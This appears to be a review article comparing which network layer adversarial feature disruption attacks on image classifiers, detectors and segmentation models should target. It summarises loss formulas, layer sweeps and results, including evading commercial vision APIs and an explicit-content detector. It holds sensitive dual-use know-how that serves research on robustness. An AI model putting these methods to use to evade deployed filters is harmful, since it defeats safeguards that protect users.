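# Which network layer to attack: generality against strength in feature disruption attacks on image models

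## What feature disruption attacks do and what layer choice means

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly so that a neural network misclassifies it. The alteration, called a perturbation, is small enough that a person sees little or no difference. An image network processes a picture in layers. Each layer computes a set of numbers, its activations, from those of the layer before, and the last layer gives an answer such as "tabby cat". Most attacks target that final answer. A feature disruption attack targets the activations at one layer partway through the network, in the hope that the image will cause errors in many networks, including ones that do a different job from the network the attacker has access to.

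The attacker has to choose which layer to disrupt, and this choice is usually described as a tradeoff between generality and strength. Attacks on early layers disrupt features that nearly every vision system needs but have weak effects, while attacks on late layers can do heavy damage but only to one task. Based on this tradeoff, researchers have variously recommended attacking early or middle layers, the deepest layer that different models still share, or several layers together.

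### Surrogate, target and budget

The surrogate is the network the attacker holds. The attacker knows its weights and can compute gradients on it, which measure how much any internal quantity would change if a given pixel changed. The target is the network the attack is meant to fool, and the attacker does not see its weights. An attack transfers when it succeeds against a target the attacker never had access to. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than a hundred attacks of this type and calls the target the "victim model".

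The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change allowed to any of a pixel's three colour values, on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Wang and colleagues use ε = 16 as their standard setting, about 6% of the range. Comparisons between attacks mean little unless the budgets match, because an attacker with a large enough budget could replace the whole picture.

The measure of an attack's damage depends on the target model's task. For a classifier, the simplest measure is accuracy after attack, the share of perturbed images that the target still classifies correctly. Object detectors, which draw boxes around objects and name them, are scored by mean average precision (mAP). A predicted box counts as correct if it has the right class and overlaps the true box enough. For each class, average precision combines how many of the predicted boxes are correct with how many of the true objects the detector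 found, and mAP is the mean over classes. Segmentation models, which assign a class to every pixel, are scored by mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, this divides the area where prediction and truth agree by the area that either of them covers, and the results are averaged over classes. A stronger attack lowers all three scores but raises the attack success rate, which is the share of images that the target gets wrong.

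### Three kinds of transfer

The easiest case is cross-model transfer, where surrogate and target are different networks trained on the same data for the same task. Wang and colleagues made adversarial images on ResNet-50, a common classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection. Their attack, MI-FGSM, follows the gradient of the classification loss in small steps and carries momentum from one step to the next. The images fooled ResNet-50 99.9% of the time, but fooled VGG-16, an older network of similar type, 57.9% of the time and a vision transformer, which has a quite different architecture, only 14.5% of the time. The attack was therefore much weaker on the other networks, even though the task was the same.

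An attack transfers across domains when it succeeds against a classifier trained on different images and classes. In *Beyond ImageNet Attack*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) used VGG-16 trained on ImageNet as the surrogate and attacked classifiers for other datasets at ε = 10. Accuracy fell from 93.78% to 57.38% on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, but only from 96.03% to 90.44% on SVHN, a set of house-number digits.

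In cross-task transfer, the target model produces a different kind of output from the model used to make the attack. Lu, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Cross-task Black-Box Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction*, perturbed ImageNet photos at ε = 16 using only a VGG-16 classifier, then ran them through detectors and segmentation models. The photos had no hand-drawn boxes or outlines, so they scored each model against its own output on the clean photo, which makes the unperturbed score 100 by definition. On this scale, the detector YOLOv3 dropped to an mAP of 17.0 and the segmentation model DeepLabv3 to an mIoU of 16.5. Their tables for two other datasets, COCO and VOC, use human annotations but list no scores for clean images, so readers can use them to rank attacks but not to tell how much an attack lowered a model's score.

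### The general attack

Let x be the clean image and δ the perturbation. Let f_l be the surrogate cut off at layer l, so that f_l(x) is the set of activations there and everything later in the network is discarded. The attack is then:

maximise D( f_l(x + δ), f_l(x) ) over δ, subject to |δ_i| ≤ ε for every pixel i

Here l is the attacked layer and D is the feature disruption loss, which measures how far the perturbed activations have moved from the clean ones. The attacker runs x + δ through the surrogate up to layer l, computes D, and backpropagates to find the gradient of D with respect to each pixel. The attacker then moves each pixel a small step in the direction that raises D and clips any pixel that has passed the limit. This repeats for a fixed number of steps; Wang and colleagues use 10 by default for untargeted attacks, and Lu and colleagues use 100. If the loss is a plain distance,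 it is at its minimum of zero when δ = 0 and the gradient vanishes, so the attack has to start with a small random perturbation.

D can be the squared distance between the two sets of activations. Zhang and colleagues instead lower their cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers match in pattern, regardless of their overall size. They also train a second network, a generator, to produce the perturbed image in one pass, with clipping to keep it within the budget, but the loss is still computed on one layer of the surrogate. Dispersion reduction, the method of Lu and colleagues, departs further from the formula by leaving out the clean activations and reducing the spread of the perturbed ones. The Intermediate Level Attack starts from a finished adversarial image and increases the difference it already makes at a chosen layer.

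An output-loss attack maximises L( f(x + δ), y ), where f is the whole surrogate network, y is the correct label and L is usually cross-entropy, a loss that grows as the network assigns less probability to that label. The constraint on δ is the same, but the attacker now needs a label and a definition of error, both of which are specific to one task. Lu and colleagues argue that such attacks should therefore transfer poorly to other tasks, and Zhang and colleagues similarly argue that a loss on the last layer may overfit to the surrogate's domain.

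This reasoning is plausible, but it overstates how large and consistent the gap is. On CIFAR-10, with VGG-16 as surrogate, Zhang and colleagues found that a generator trained on an output loss left accuracy at 66.41%, against 57.38% for their feature loss. With DenseNet-169 as surrogate, the output loss lowered accuracy more, to 67.75%, against 72.02% for the feature loss.

Attacking a layer means choosing it as the place to measure success while searching for δ. The attacker changes only the pixels, so a perturbation chosen for its effect at layer 5 also alters layers 1 to 4 and any later layers. The disturbance at a layer is the size of the change there, and it can be large even at layers that the attacker's loss does not include.

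To find out which layer works best, researchers run a layer sweep, in which they repeat one attack at several layers, keep everything else fixed, and compare the damage. Comparing sweeps across networks of different length requires relative depth, which is a layer's position as a fraction of the total number of layers. This fraction depends on which layers one counts. The seventh convolutional layer of VGG-16 is at 54% depth (7/13) if one counts only convolutional layers, but at 44% (7/16) if one also counts the three fully connected layers at the end.

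### From edges to classes

Depth might matter because image networks learn different features at different layers. In a convolutional network, each early unit responds to a small patch of the picture, and first-layer units nearly always detect edges at some angle (Gabor filters) or blobs of colour. Deeper layers respond to textures and then to parts, such as an eye or a wheel, and the final layer has one unit per class. The first layer's features look useful for any visual task, while the final layer is useful only for the task the network was trained on.

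Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, measured where in a network features change from general to specific. They split the 1,000 ImageNet classes at random into two groups of 500, A and B, with about 645,000 images each, and trained an eight-layer network on each group. Then, for each n from 1 to 7, they copied the first n layers of the A network into a new network, froze them, and trained the remaining layers on B from random weights. If the new network does as well as one trained on B from the start, the first n layers must hold features that are useful for both A and B.

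*Neural Networks Trained to Solve Differential Equations Learn General Representations* (2018), which builds on the same protocol, notes that factors other than generality also affect how the new network performs, so a fall in accuracy could have another cause. Yosinski and colleagues controlled for this by also testing frozen layers from a network already trained on B. Any loss in that test cannot come from features that suit the wrong task.

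The network trained on B alone reached 62.5% accuracy. Layers 1 and 2 of the A network transferred almost perfectly, layer 3 lost a little accuracy, and layers 4 to 7 lost more. But the control also got worse in the middle of the network, most of all at layers 4 and 5, because neighbouring layers had adapted to each other during training. With one side of the join frozen, the other could not relearn the fit. This caused most of the loss at layers 3 to 5, and specialisation to task A was the main cause only at layers 6 and 7. The middle layers are therefore more general than the raw accuracy curve suggests. This gives some support to Zhang and colleagues, who cite the experiment for the view that intermediate layers "presumably" extract general features.

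How well copied features transfer also depends on how different the tasks are. A random split makes tasks A and B similar, since each gets about half of the cat classes and half of the dog classes. When Yosinski and colleagues instead separated 551 man-made classes from 449 natural ones, the loss in accuracy at the deepest copied layer was 25%, compared with 8% for the random split. Copied features still did much better than random weights, which gave close to chance accuracy when used in three or more layers.

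This experiment measured the reuse of features in training, not attacks, and citations of it tend to understate the gap between the two. In the experiment, the new network contains layers taken from A, whereas the target of an attack has its own separately learned weights, and the attacker needs the same pixels to disrupt the features of both networks. Two networks may both contain edge detectors and still react differently to the same pattern of small changes. Every task in the experiment was ImageNet classification, so it included no detector or segmentation model. It also did not measure strength, meaning how much damage a fixed budget can do at each depth.

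### The trade-off as a hypothesis

A simple invented example shows how generality could trade off against strength. An image has two pixels, and the attacker can change each by at most 1. The changes are δ₁ and δ₂. Task A depends on their sum, δ₁ + δ₂, and task B on their difference, δ₁ − δ₂. The damage to each task is the absolute value of the quantity it depends on.

A shallow attack knows nothing of either task and maximises the overall size of the change, δ₁² + δ₂². The maximum is 2, and all four corners of the allowed square reach it:

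| Corner (δ₁, δ₂) | Damage to A | Damage to B |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| (−1, −1) | 2 | 0 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 2 |
| (−1, 1) | 0 | 2 |

The corners tie, so the attack has no bias toward any of them, and over many images the damage to each task averages 1. An attack on task A's output instead maximises the size of δ₁ + δ₂, so it always ends at one of the first two corners, with damage 2 to A and 0 to B.

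The damages to the two tasks always add up to twice the larger of the two pixel changes, so their total cannot exceed 2. The attacker only decides how to divide it. The shallow attack divides it evenly on average, but on any single image it ruins one task and leaves the other untouched. The perturbation (1, 0) would do damage 1 to each task, but the shallow attack does not select it because its overall size is only 1.

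The example guarantees a tradeoff between generality and strength because its tasks share nothing but the pixels. Whether real networks behave this way has to be tested. The hypothesis is that attacking a deeper layer does more damage to targets that resemble the surrogate, but spoils features that fewer other targets depend on. Yosinski and colleagues' results are relevant only to the second part of this hypothesis. Lu and colleagues also present the similarity of early features across vision models as a hypothesis.

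If the hypothesis is right, the best layer to attack should be deep when the surrogate and target perform the same task, and earlier the more their tasks differ. Layer sweeps against several kinds of target can test this. It would be evidence against the hypothesis if one layer worked best against every target, or if changing the layer made little difference compared with changing the loss or running the attack for longer.

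## The case for early and middle layers

The case for attacking early or middle layers starts with an attacker who does not know what task the target model performs. Lu and colleagues give the example of a spammer who embeds a web address in a pornographic picture. The website that receives it may run a text reader, an explicit-content detector or both, and the spammer has to evade whichever it uses. An output-loss attack suits this case poorly, because the spammer cannot define an error for an output of unknown form.

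All of these systems, though, have to find edges and textures before they can find letters or bodies. Later layers work only with what earlier layers pass on, so destroying the early features deprives every later layer of information, whatever the network's task. This works across networks only if they respond to much the same early features, as Lu and colleagues hypothesize.

The way developers build vision systems makes the hypothesis more believable. *Task-generalizable Adversarial Attack based on Perceptual Metric* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2018) points out that detectors and segmentation models commonly build on a classifier trained on ImageNet, so the surrogate and the target may have learned their early features from the same photos. The task-specific layers, which differ most between systems, come at the end.

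### Dispersion reduction

Lu and colleagues took the idea for their attack, dispersion reduction, from photographic contrast. If someone turns the contrast of a photo down far enough, the objects in it become impossible to pick out. The attack does the same to a feature map, which is the grid of activations that a convolutional layer produces. Its loss is the standard deviation of the activations a₁, …, aₙ at the attacked layer:

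Std(a) = √( Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)² / (n − 1) )

Here ā is the average activation. The attacker minimises the spread of activations around ā within the pixel budget. The spread would be zero if every activation had the same value, and the map would then contain no information about what was in the picture or where.

The search follows the same loop as other feature disruption attacks, except that the attacker moves the pixels against the gradient to lower the loss. Lu and colleagues use a step size of 4. They can start from the clean image because the values in its feature map are already spread out, so the gradient there is not zero. An earlier version, *Enhancing Cross-task Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019), uses the same loss but takes its steps with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the size of each pixel's step to that pixel's past gradients.

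### The logit argument

To explain why a flat feature map should cause errors, Lu and colleagues use a simplified network in which the attacked activations feed straight into the output. The logit of a class is its score before the network converts scores into probabilities. In the simplified network, the logit of the correct class c is a weighted sum of the activations:

y_c = w_c · a

A small step that lowers the standard deviation moves every activation toward the average:

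a′ ≈ a − α (a − ā) / ((n − 1) Std(a))

where α is the size of the step. Putting a′ into the formula for the logit gives the change in the correct class's score:

Δy_c = −α Cov(w_c, a) / Std(a)

The covariance is positive when the class's largest weights are on the most active features. Lu and colleagues have an extra factor of 2√(n − 1) because they use a different constant in the derivative, but it does not affect the sign. They reason that w_c and a must be closely aligned in an image that the network classifies correctly, so the covariance is positive and the logit falls. Since y_c could be any activation that is useful for any task, they conclude that the attack does not depend on the task.

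The weak step is inferring a positive covariance from a large logit. The logit equals (n − 1) Cov(w_c, a) + n w̄_c ā, so it can be large just because the average weight and the average activation are large. In an invented case with two features, a = (3, 1), the correct class has weights (1, 2) and the only other class has weights (1, 0). The logits are 5 and 3, so the classifier is right. If the attack succeeds completely and flattens the features to (2, 2), the logits become 6 and 2. The classifier is now more confident in the correct answer, because the covariance for the correct class was −1 and flattening removed it.

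Even when the correct logit falls, the classifier may still be right, because flattening also lowers the logits of other classes. If the weights of every class have the same average, partial flattening shrinks all the gaps between logits by the same factor, and the correct class keeps the highest logit until the map is completely flat. The argument is therefore stronger for detectors than for classifiers. A detector usually drops any box whose score is below a threshold, so a lower score is enough to lose the object. This fits Lu and colleagues' observation that their attack makes objects disappear from the output of detectors and segmentation models.

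The simplified network also lets the attacker change activations freely, but a real attacker can change only pixels, and a pixel change that flattens some activations will disturb others. The simplified network also leaves out every layer between the attacked one and the output. In VGG-16, Lu and colleagues chose to attack conv3-3, which is followed by six convolutional layers and three fully connected layers.

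The argument would apply most exactly to the last hidden layer, where the logits are weighted sums of the activations. It does not favour any particular depth, so any reason to prefer early or middle layers has to come from experiments.

### The VGG-16 sweep

Lu and colleagues ran dispersion reduction at different convolutional layers of VGG-16, using photos from PASCAL VOC2012. They tested the altered photos on two detectors, YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, and two segmentation models, DeepLabv3 and FCN. Attacks on the middle layers lowered these models' scores more than attacks near the input or the output.

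Jia and colleagues present this sweep only as a graph, but they give figures for a smaller comparison on 1,000 ImageNet photos. They attacked a shallow, a middle and a deep layer of two surrogates, and measured the accuracy of two classifiers (Inception-v3 and DenseNet) and the mAP of two detectors (RetinaNet and YOLOv3). Lower scores mean a stronger attack.

| Target | VGG-16, shallow (conv1-2) | VGG-16, middle (conv3-3) | VGG-16, deep (conv5-1) | ResNet-152, shallow (conv1) | ResNet-152, middle (conv3-8-3) | ResNet-152, deep (conv5-3-3) |
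|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 (accuracy) | 52.5% | 28.7% | 35.5% | 53.7% | 25.8% | 28.4% |
| DenseNet (accuracy) | 29.3% | 34.6% | 44.8% | 63.1% | 34.7% | 41.5% |
| RetinaNet (mAP) | 31.8 | 18.3 | 34.0 | 28.3 | 29.5 | 20.5 |
| YOLOv3 (mAP) | 42.3 | 33.8 | 41.5 | 57.3 | 41.6 | 38.5 |

Jia and colleagues conclude that middle layers are the best to attack, and in five of the eight comparisons they are. But the results with ResNet-152 as surrogate fit the theory poorly. Attacking its deep layer did the most damage to both detectors, which are the targets that an attack on shared features is meant to reach. Attacking its middle layer did the most damage only to the classifiers, which do the same task as the surrogate. The VGG-16 results fit the theory better, since attacking the middle layer did more damage than attacking the deep layer for all four targets.

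"Middle" also refers to different relative depths in different networks. Counting only convolutional layers, conv3-3 is the seventh of 13 in VGG-16, while conv3-8-3 is the 34th of 151 in ResNet-152.

Alongside their sweep, Lu and colleagues plotted the standard deviation of each VGG-16 layer before and after the attack. It fell most at the middle layers, where the attack also did the most damage. They infer that the pixel budget limits the reduction at the initial layers, and that the standard deviation near the output is already too small to fall much further.

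Lu and colleagues measured the fall, but the two causes are only a plausible interpretation of it. If the budget limits attacks on early layers, the best layer should move toward the input as the budget grows and deeper as it shrinks. They ran all their experiments at ε = 16, so their results don't test this. The height of the curve also depends on scale, because a layer with large activations can show a large fall in standard deviation while losing only a small share of its spread. They then use the curve as a guide for picking a layer, but a match on one surrogate is too little evidence for that.

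With the attacked layer fixed at conv3-3, the attack transferred widely. Lu and colleagues sent perturbed images to four Google Cloud Vision services, whose networks they could not inspect, and scored each service against its own output on the clean images. With 100 images per dataset, accuracy fell to 23% for image labels and 35% for explicit content, the mAP for objects fell to 32.9, and the text reader recognised only 4.1% of words correctly. This is good evidence that one middle-layer attack can damage several tasks at once. The test does not show that attacking a deeper layer would have done worse, because they attacked only one layer of each surrogate.

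### Distorting a perceptual metric

Naseer and colleagues had attacked the same VGG-16 layer a year earlier with a different loss. They relied on the finding that distances between VGG activations agree well with human judgements of how different two images look. Engineers minimise this distance when they train systems to restore blurred photos, while Naseer and colleagues search for the perturbation that maximises it within the budget. They start from random noise, as a distance loss requires, and take up to 100 steps.

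One experiment gave a reason to expect that distorting features would help an attack transfer to other networks. When a plain iterative output-loss attack on a surrogate, Inception-v3, ran for more steps, it distorted the surrogate's features less and did less damage to a second network, Inception-v4. Adding momentum kept the distortion from shrinking. This is only a correlation in one pair of networks, but it suggests that a perturbation can become better at fooling the surrogate while disrupting its features less.

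The attack greatly reduced performance in both object detection and segmentation. RetinaNet's mAP on COCO fell from 53.78 to 22.75 at ε = 8 and to 5.16 at ε = 16. SegNet, a segmentation model, labelled 79.70% of pixels correctly in unperturbed driving scenes, 52.48% at ε = 8 and 32.59% at ε = 16. Compressing the perturbed images as JPEGs before detection, a common defence, made almost no difference at ε = 16.

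Some classifiers resisted the feature attack much better than others. It reduced Inception-v3's accuracy from 95.3% to 5.1%, but reduced the accuracy of a classifier trained partly on adversarial images only from 96.9% to 75.3%. An output-loss attack on the same surrogate reduced the second classifier's accuracy further, to 56.3%. Both classifiers do the same task as the surrogate, so a shared task did not guarantee that the feature attack would work.

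These results support the claim that a middle-layer attack can cross tasks. Naseer and colleagues report no layer sweep, however, so we can't tell how it compares with an attack on another layer. They chose conv3-3 because earlier work had found that adversarial images made on VGG networks transfer well. That is a reason to use VGG as the surrogate, but not to prefer its seventh convolutional layer to its third or twelfth. They add that distorting several layers at once "did not notably increase attack success".

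### Attacking what fine-tuning leaves alone

*Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations* (Ban and Dong, 2022) makes a different argument for early layers. Many developers download a public network and fine-tune it, meaning they continue training it on their own data. An attacker can download the same network and use it as the surrogate. The target is then a modified copy of the surrogate, so the attacker should disrupt the parts that fine-tuning changes least.

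To find out what that is, Ban and Dong measured how far the parameters at each level had moved during fine-tuning. They did this for two ResNets and a vision transformer, and in each case the parameters moved more at higher levels. Their attack therefore targets the first layer by default. It looks for a single perturbation δ that makes the activations there as large as possible, on average, over ImageNet photos x:

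maximise E‖f₁(x + δ)‖² over δ, subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε

The attacker adds the same δ to every image, including images from datasets the attacker has never seen. The budget is 0.05 on a scale of 0 to 1, or about 13 on a scale of 0 to 255. Success is the error rate of the fine-tuned classifier, averaged over ten datasets covering subjects such as car models, pets and textures. The attack produced average error rates of 66.89% on ResNet-101, 71.16% on ResNet-50 and 94.00% on the transformer.

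Ban and Dong divided each network into five blocks for their layer sweep. The attack worked better on the fine-tuned classifiers the lower the block. On ImageNet, the data used to train the surrogate, the middle blocks were best, as in Lu and colleagues' sweep. Because the loss was the same throughout, this is the clearest evidence that the best layer to attack can move toward the input when the target's data change.

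In a second experiment, Ban and Dong attacked the first two blocks of ResNet-50 together, then added a loss on blocks 3 to 5 and gradually increased its weight. Average success barely changed up to a weight of 10, falling from 72.64% to 71.48%, but dropped to 62.44% at a weight of 100, when the deep blocks dominated. CIFAR-10 was a large exception, with success rising from 64.41% to 86.99% with the same change. They ran each experiment only once, so differences of a point or two mean little.

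Comparing the first-layer attack with others shows a similar reversal. On ResNet-101, a universal attack that uses the surrogate's predictions caused errors on 88.14% of ImageNet photos but only 43.86% of images in the ten new datasets. The first-layer attack caused errors on only 37.44% of ImageNet photos but about 67% of images in the new datasets. This looks very much like a trade of strength for generality, although the two attacks differ in their loss as well as their layer.

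Ban and Dong attribute the wide reach of their attack to gradient alignment, the average cosine similarity between the gradients that different photos produce. Alignment is high when the pixel changes that help the attack on one photo also help it on others. On ResNet-101 it was 0.61 for the first-layer attack and 0.002 for the attack on predictions. They claim that, across all the attacks they compared, those with higher alignment were more successful on fine-tuned models, but this pattern depends heavily on their own attack. Among the other seven, the attack with the lowest alignment did the most damage to fine-tuned models.

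The evidence across tasks is weaker. On a detector fine-tuned for COCO, the basic first-layer attack reduced mAP to 29.8, no better than the best rival attack. A variant that also attacks the second layer reduced it to 29.3, and one that also trains on random noise reduced it to 26.5.

Later work on vision transformers suggests that Ban and Dong's result depends on how the surrogate learned its features. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Downstream Transfer Attack*, used three transformers of 12 layers each. AugReg had learned from labelled photos. DINO had learned without labels, by comparing images with one another, and MAE by reconstructing pictures with parts hidden, which is also how Ban and Dong's transformer had learned. Zheng and colleagues ran Ban and Dong's attack and an attack with Naseer and colleagues' loss at layer 8, then measured the average error rate over ten datasets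 after full fine-tuning:

| Surrogate's training | Ban and Dong (first layer) | Naseer and colleagues' loss (layer 8) |
|---|---|---|
| MAE | 94.74% | 71.41% |
| DINO | 23.02% | 82.47% |
| AugReg | 34.39% | 93.60% |

The comparison is not entirely fair, since the layer-8 attack computes a new perturbation for every image while Ban and Dong's uses one for all. But Zheng and colleagues found the same pattern using a single loss and a new perturbation for every image: attacking shallow layers worked better for MAE, and attacking middle layers worked better for DINO and AugReg. They suggest that MAE relies more on its shallow features because it has to rebuild the picture step by step. With MAE, the first-layer attack also did more damage on other tasks, even though it used one perturbation for all images. It cut a detector's mAP from 51.5 to 35.7 and a segmentation model's mIoU from 48.13 to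 17.45, while the layer-8 attack cut them to 45.8 and 23.95.

These results also partly test Ban and Dong's explanation. If attacking the first layer works best because fine-tuning changes the deeper ones, its advantage should shrink when fine-tuning changes less. Zheng and colleagues tried two lighter methods, LoRA and AdaptFormer, which freeze the original weights and train small added parts. With MAE, the first-layer attack led by 23 points after full fine-tuning, 22 after LoRA and 5 after AdaptFormer, so only the AdaptFormer result clearly fits the explanation.

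In Ban and Dong's own results on STL-10, a set of photos in ten classes, a model's accuracy under attack fell from 55.02% after 5 rounds of fine-tuning to 28.96% after 19. Longer fine-tuning made the attack more effective, even though it gave the parameters more time to move away from the surrogate's. The attack clearly still works after fine-tuning, but small parameter changes can't be the whole reason.

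### Why the first layer seldom wins

One objection to the argument from shared features is that the first layers, which are the most general, are not always the best to attack. In the experiment by Yosinski and colleagues, the first two layers moved to a new task almost without loss. Yet a shallow layer was best in only one of eight cases in Jia and colleagues' comparison, and in Lu and colleagues' sweep, attacking the middle of VGG-16 worked better than attacking the start.

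The best reply is that generality determines how many targets an attack can reach, but the budget limits how much it can do to each one. Consider an edge between a dark area with pixel value 50 and a bright area with value 200. With a budget of ε = 16, the attacker can raise the dark side to 66 and lower the bright side to 184, which reduces the contrast from 150 to 118. An edge detector in the first layer will still respond strongly. The attacker can erase a faint texture, but not the main outlines of the picture. A deeper unit combines the output of many edge detectors, so small changes to each can add up to a large change in the unit. This example illustrates how Lu and colleagues interpret their curve, and it shares their interpretation's weakness, which is that none of these studies tested a range of budgets.

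A result from Ban and Dong shows that generality achieves little by itself. The pixels are the most general layer, since every network takes them as input. Adding the full budget of 0.05 to the pixels, without using a network to guide the change, produced average error rates of only 12.5% to 13.8% on the fine-tuned classifiers, including images they would have misclassified anyway. Using the same budget to attack the first layer produced errors on 67% to 94% of images.

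Moving from the first layers to the middle may also reduce generality less than it seems, since Yosinski and colleagues found that specialisation was only a minor cause of the loss in the middle of their network. If that also holds for attacks, a middle layer keeps most of the shared features and lets the attacker disturb them more.

Ban and Dong's sweep is the main exception, and the relationship between their surrogate and target may explain it. Their target's first layer is nearly a copy of the surrogate's, so a disturbance designed for one carries over almost unchanged to the other. An attacker has no such guarantee at any layer of a separately trained network. But the DINO and AugReg targets are also fine-tuned copies, and the middle layers worked better for them, so starting from the surrogate's weights is not enough to make the first layer the best one to attack.

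## The case for the deepest layer that models still share

An attacker often knows more about the target than Lu and colleagues' spammer does. If the target is another classifier for the same kinds of photos, it has to detect the same edges as the surrogate, and probably similar shapes and object parts. An attacker who goes no deeper than the middle layers would not target the later features that the two models share.

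Huang, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Intermediate Level Adversarial Attack for Enhanced Transferability*, hypothesize that different networks have similar features up to some layer, after which each network learns high-level features of its own. If so, the best layer to attack is the last one before the networks diverge.

They argue for attacking as late as possible because the disturbance added at a layer is close to random noise, which later layers dampen, and a late attack leaves fewer layers to dampen it. But their own method keeps the disturbance pointing in a direction that already fools the surrogate, so it should not be very random. Yosinski and colleagues provide better support for a late attack. They found that specialisation dominates only in the last layers, which suggests that features a second classifier can use continue well past the middle of the network.

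### How far networks stay alike

Later measurements of feature similarity support part of the hypothesis. *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning* (Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla, 2025) compared two ResNets and two VGG networks. The researchers showed the same images to two separately trained networks, mapped one network's activations onto the other's as closely as they could, and used the resulting correlation to measure alignment. Alignment was highest in the earliest layers and fell gradually with depth. On the strictest measure, which pairs individual units, it ranged from 0.79 to 0.23 across the layers of ResNet-50.

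*Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) reports the same gradual decline for visual concepts, followed by a slight rise near the final layers. Neither comparison found a single layer where networks diverge. "The deepest layer that models still share" is therefore a matter of degree, and an attacker loses some overlap with each deeper layer. The rise near the end also complicates the hypothesis. Two classifiers for the same classes have to produce similar answers, so low similarity can't be the only reason attacks on the last layers transfer badly in the experiments below.

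*Contravariance Theory* (2026) reviews this literature and concludes that when networks are trained on similar hard visual tasks, the early, middle and late layers of one tend to match the layers at the same stage in another. An attacker who disturbs a late layer of the surrogate can therefore hope to disturb late features in the target too.

But sharing also varies within a layer. *Convergent Learning* (2015) reports that separately trained networks learn some features reliably and others only some of the time. To look for this variation, Huang and colleagues separately attacked each of 256 channels (a channel is the feature map that one filter produces) in a late layer of ResNet18 and tested the images on another classifier, GoogLeNet. Attacks transferred better when they targeted channels whose activations varied more from photo to photo. Huang and colleagues take high variation as a sign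 that a channel holds information common to both networks, but it may only mean that the attacker can push the channel further. The experiment is consistent with both explanations.

### The Activation Attack

The Activation Attack tests deep layers with a more demanding goal than causing any error. Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples*, choose a wrong class in advance and try to make the target give that answer. For a source image x and an image x_t from the chosen class, the attacker solves:

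minimise ‖ f_l(x_t) − f_l(x + δ) ‖₂ over δ, subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε

The attack disrupts the features of an image x by moving them toward those of a target image, x_t. For example, a picture of a dog should end up with activations like those of a picture of a plane. The attacker uses class labels only to choose x_t, and the loss contains no labels.

For each source image, Inkawhich and colleagues pick a wrong class at random. From a library of 100 test images of that class, they choose the one whose activations at layer l are furthest from those of the source. They then change the source image in ten steps of ε/10 per pixel, using momentum. The steps can't add up to more than ε, so they only need to clip each pixel to its valid range.

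The method assumes that moving an image from "dog" toward "plane" inside the surrogate also moves it toward "plane" inside the target. If the target has the same features but arranges classes differently, the attack might still cause an error, but seldom the chosen one. Targeted success, the rate at which the target gives the chosen answer, is therefore a stricter test of how much the two models share than the error rate is.

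### Depth on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Inkawhich and colleagues attacked layers spread evenly through two surrogates trained on CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 and VGG19bn (a 19-layer VGG network with batch normalisation). The perturbation budget was 0.07 for pixels scaled from 0 to 1, or about 18 on the 0-to-255 scale. Attacks transferred best from the deeper layers of DenseNet-121 and the middle layers of VGG19bn. They also ran a smaller test on ImageNet with DenseNet-121.

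The table compares an attack on the best layer in each sweep with the strongest alternative, a momentum attack on the surrogate's output that aims at the same wrong class. The target model is always a ResNet-50 trained on the same data as the surrogate.

| Surrogate and data | Best layer | Error, Activation Attack | Error, output-loss attack | Targeted success, Activation Attack | Targeted success, output-loss attack |
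|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-10 | 21 | 91.49% | 84.12% | 75.13% | 42.53% |
| VGG19bn, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 80.81% | 76.19% | 55.64% | 37.72% |
| DenseNet-121, ImageNet | 7 | 80.58% | 47.75% | 2.57% | 2.25% |

Inkawhich and colleagues give the first error as 91.42% in their text, slightly below the figure in their table. Either way, ResNet-50 did no better than random guessing, which is wrong 90% of the time with ten classes. The gain in error over the output-loss attack is modest, and it might be smaller against an attack aimed at any wrong answer, since all the attacks in this comparison aimed at a chosen class. The gain in targeted success is much larger. Three quarters of the images made at layer 21 received the chosen wrong label from a network the attacker had not used, which is good evidence that the two networks arrange classes similarly in their deep layers.

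On ImageNet, by contrast, attacks on early and middle layers transferred best. They caused many errors in the target model, but it almost never gave the chosen answer. Inkawhich and colleagues conclude that the ImageNet networks arrange their classes less similarly than the CIFAR-10 networks do, and they attribute this to lower accuracy. Both ImageNet models get about a quarter of test images wrong, compared with 5% to 7% on CIFAR-10. ImageNet also has 1,000 classes instead of ten, which makes it harder to hit a particular one.

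The hypothesis can explain this result if the networks share less of their late layers on ImageNet, because the last shared layer would then come earlier, and so should the best layer to attack. But the same reasoning could explain almost any other best layer. To test it, researchers would have to measure how similar the surrogate's and target's features are at each layer, use those measurements to predict the best layer, and only then run the attack. Neither Inkawhich and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues did so.

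### A curve that belongs to the surrogate

For a given surrogate on CIFAR-10, attack success rose and fell at the same layers when the target changed. This held for ResNet-50 and VGG19bn as targets when DenseNet-121 was the surrogate, and for ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 when VGG19bn was the surrogate. An attacker could therefore find a good layer by testing attacks on a second network of their own.

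The best layer stayed the same across these classifiers, which is convenient for the attacker but complicates the idea of a last shared layer. How much two networks share should depend on both of them, so the best layer should change with the target. It may have stayed the same because all these classifiers diverge from the surrogate at about the same depth, or because the best layer depends mostly on the surrogate's structure.

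Inkawhich and colleagues looked for a property of the surrogate that would explain which layer is best to attack. They first measured the angles between activations for pairs of images from the same class and pairs from different classes. Classes became well separated late in DenseNet-121 and earlier in VGG19bn, which roughly matches the best layers, but the layer with the widest separation was not always the best one.

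They also measured how far the attack moved each image along the two directions in which clean images vary most. On CIFAR-10, attacks on the layers that transferred well tended to move images further along those directions, even though they changed the pixels less in total. The pattern was weaker on ImageNet, where no layer had well-separated classes. Among the layers with some separation, attacks on layers 10 to 15 moved images furthest, but the best layer to attack was layer 7. Inkawhich and colleagues write that "none of these results have been absolutely conclusive".

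### The Intermediate Level Attack

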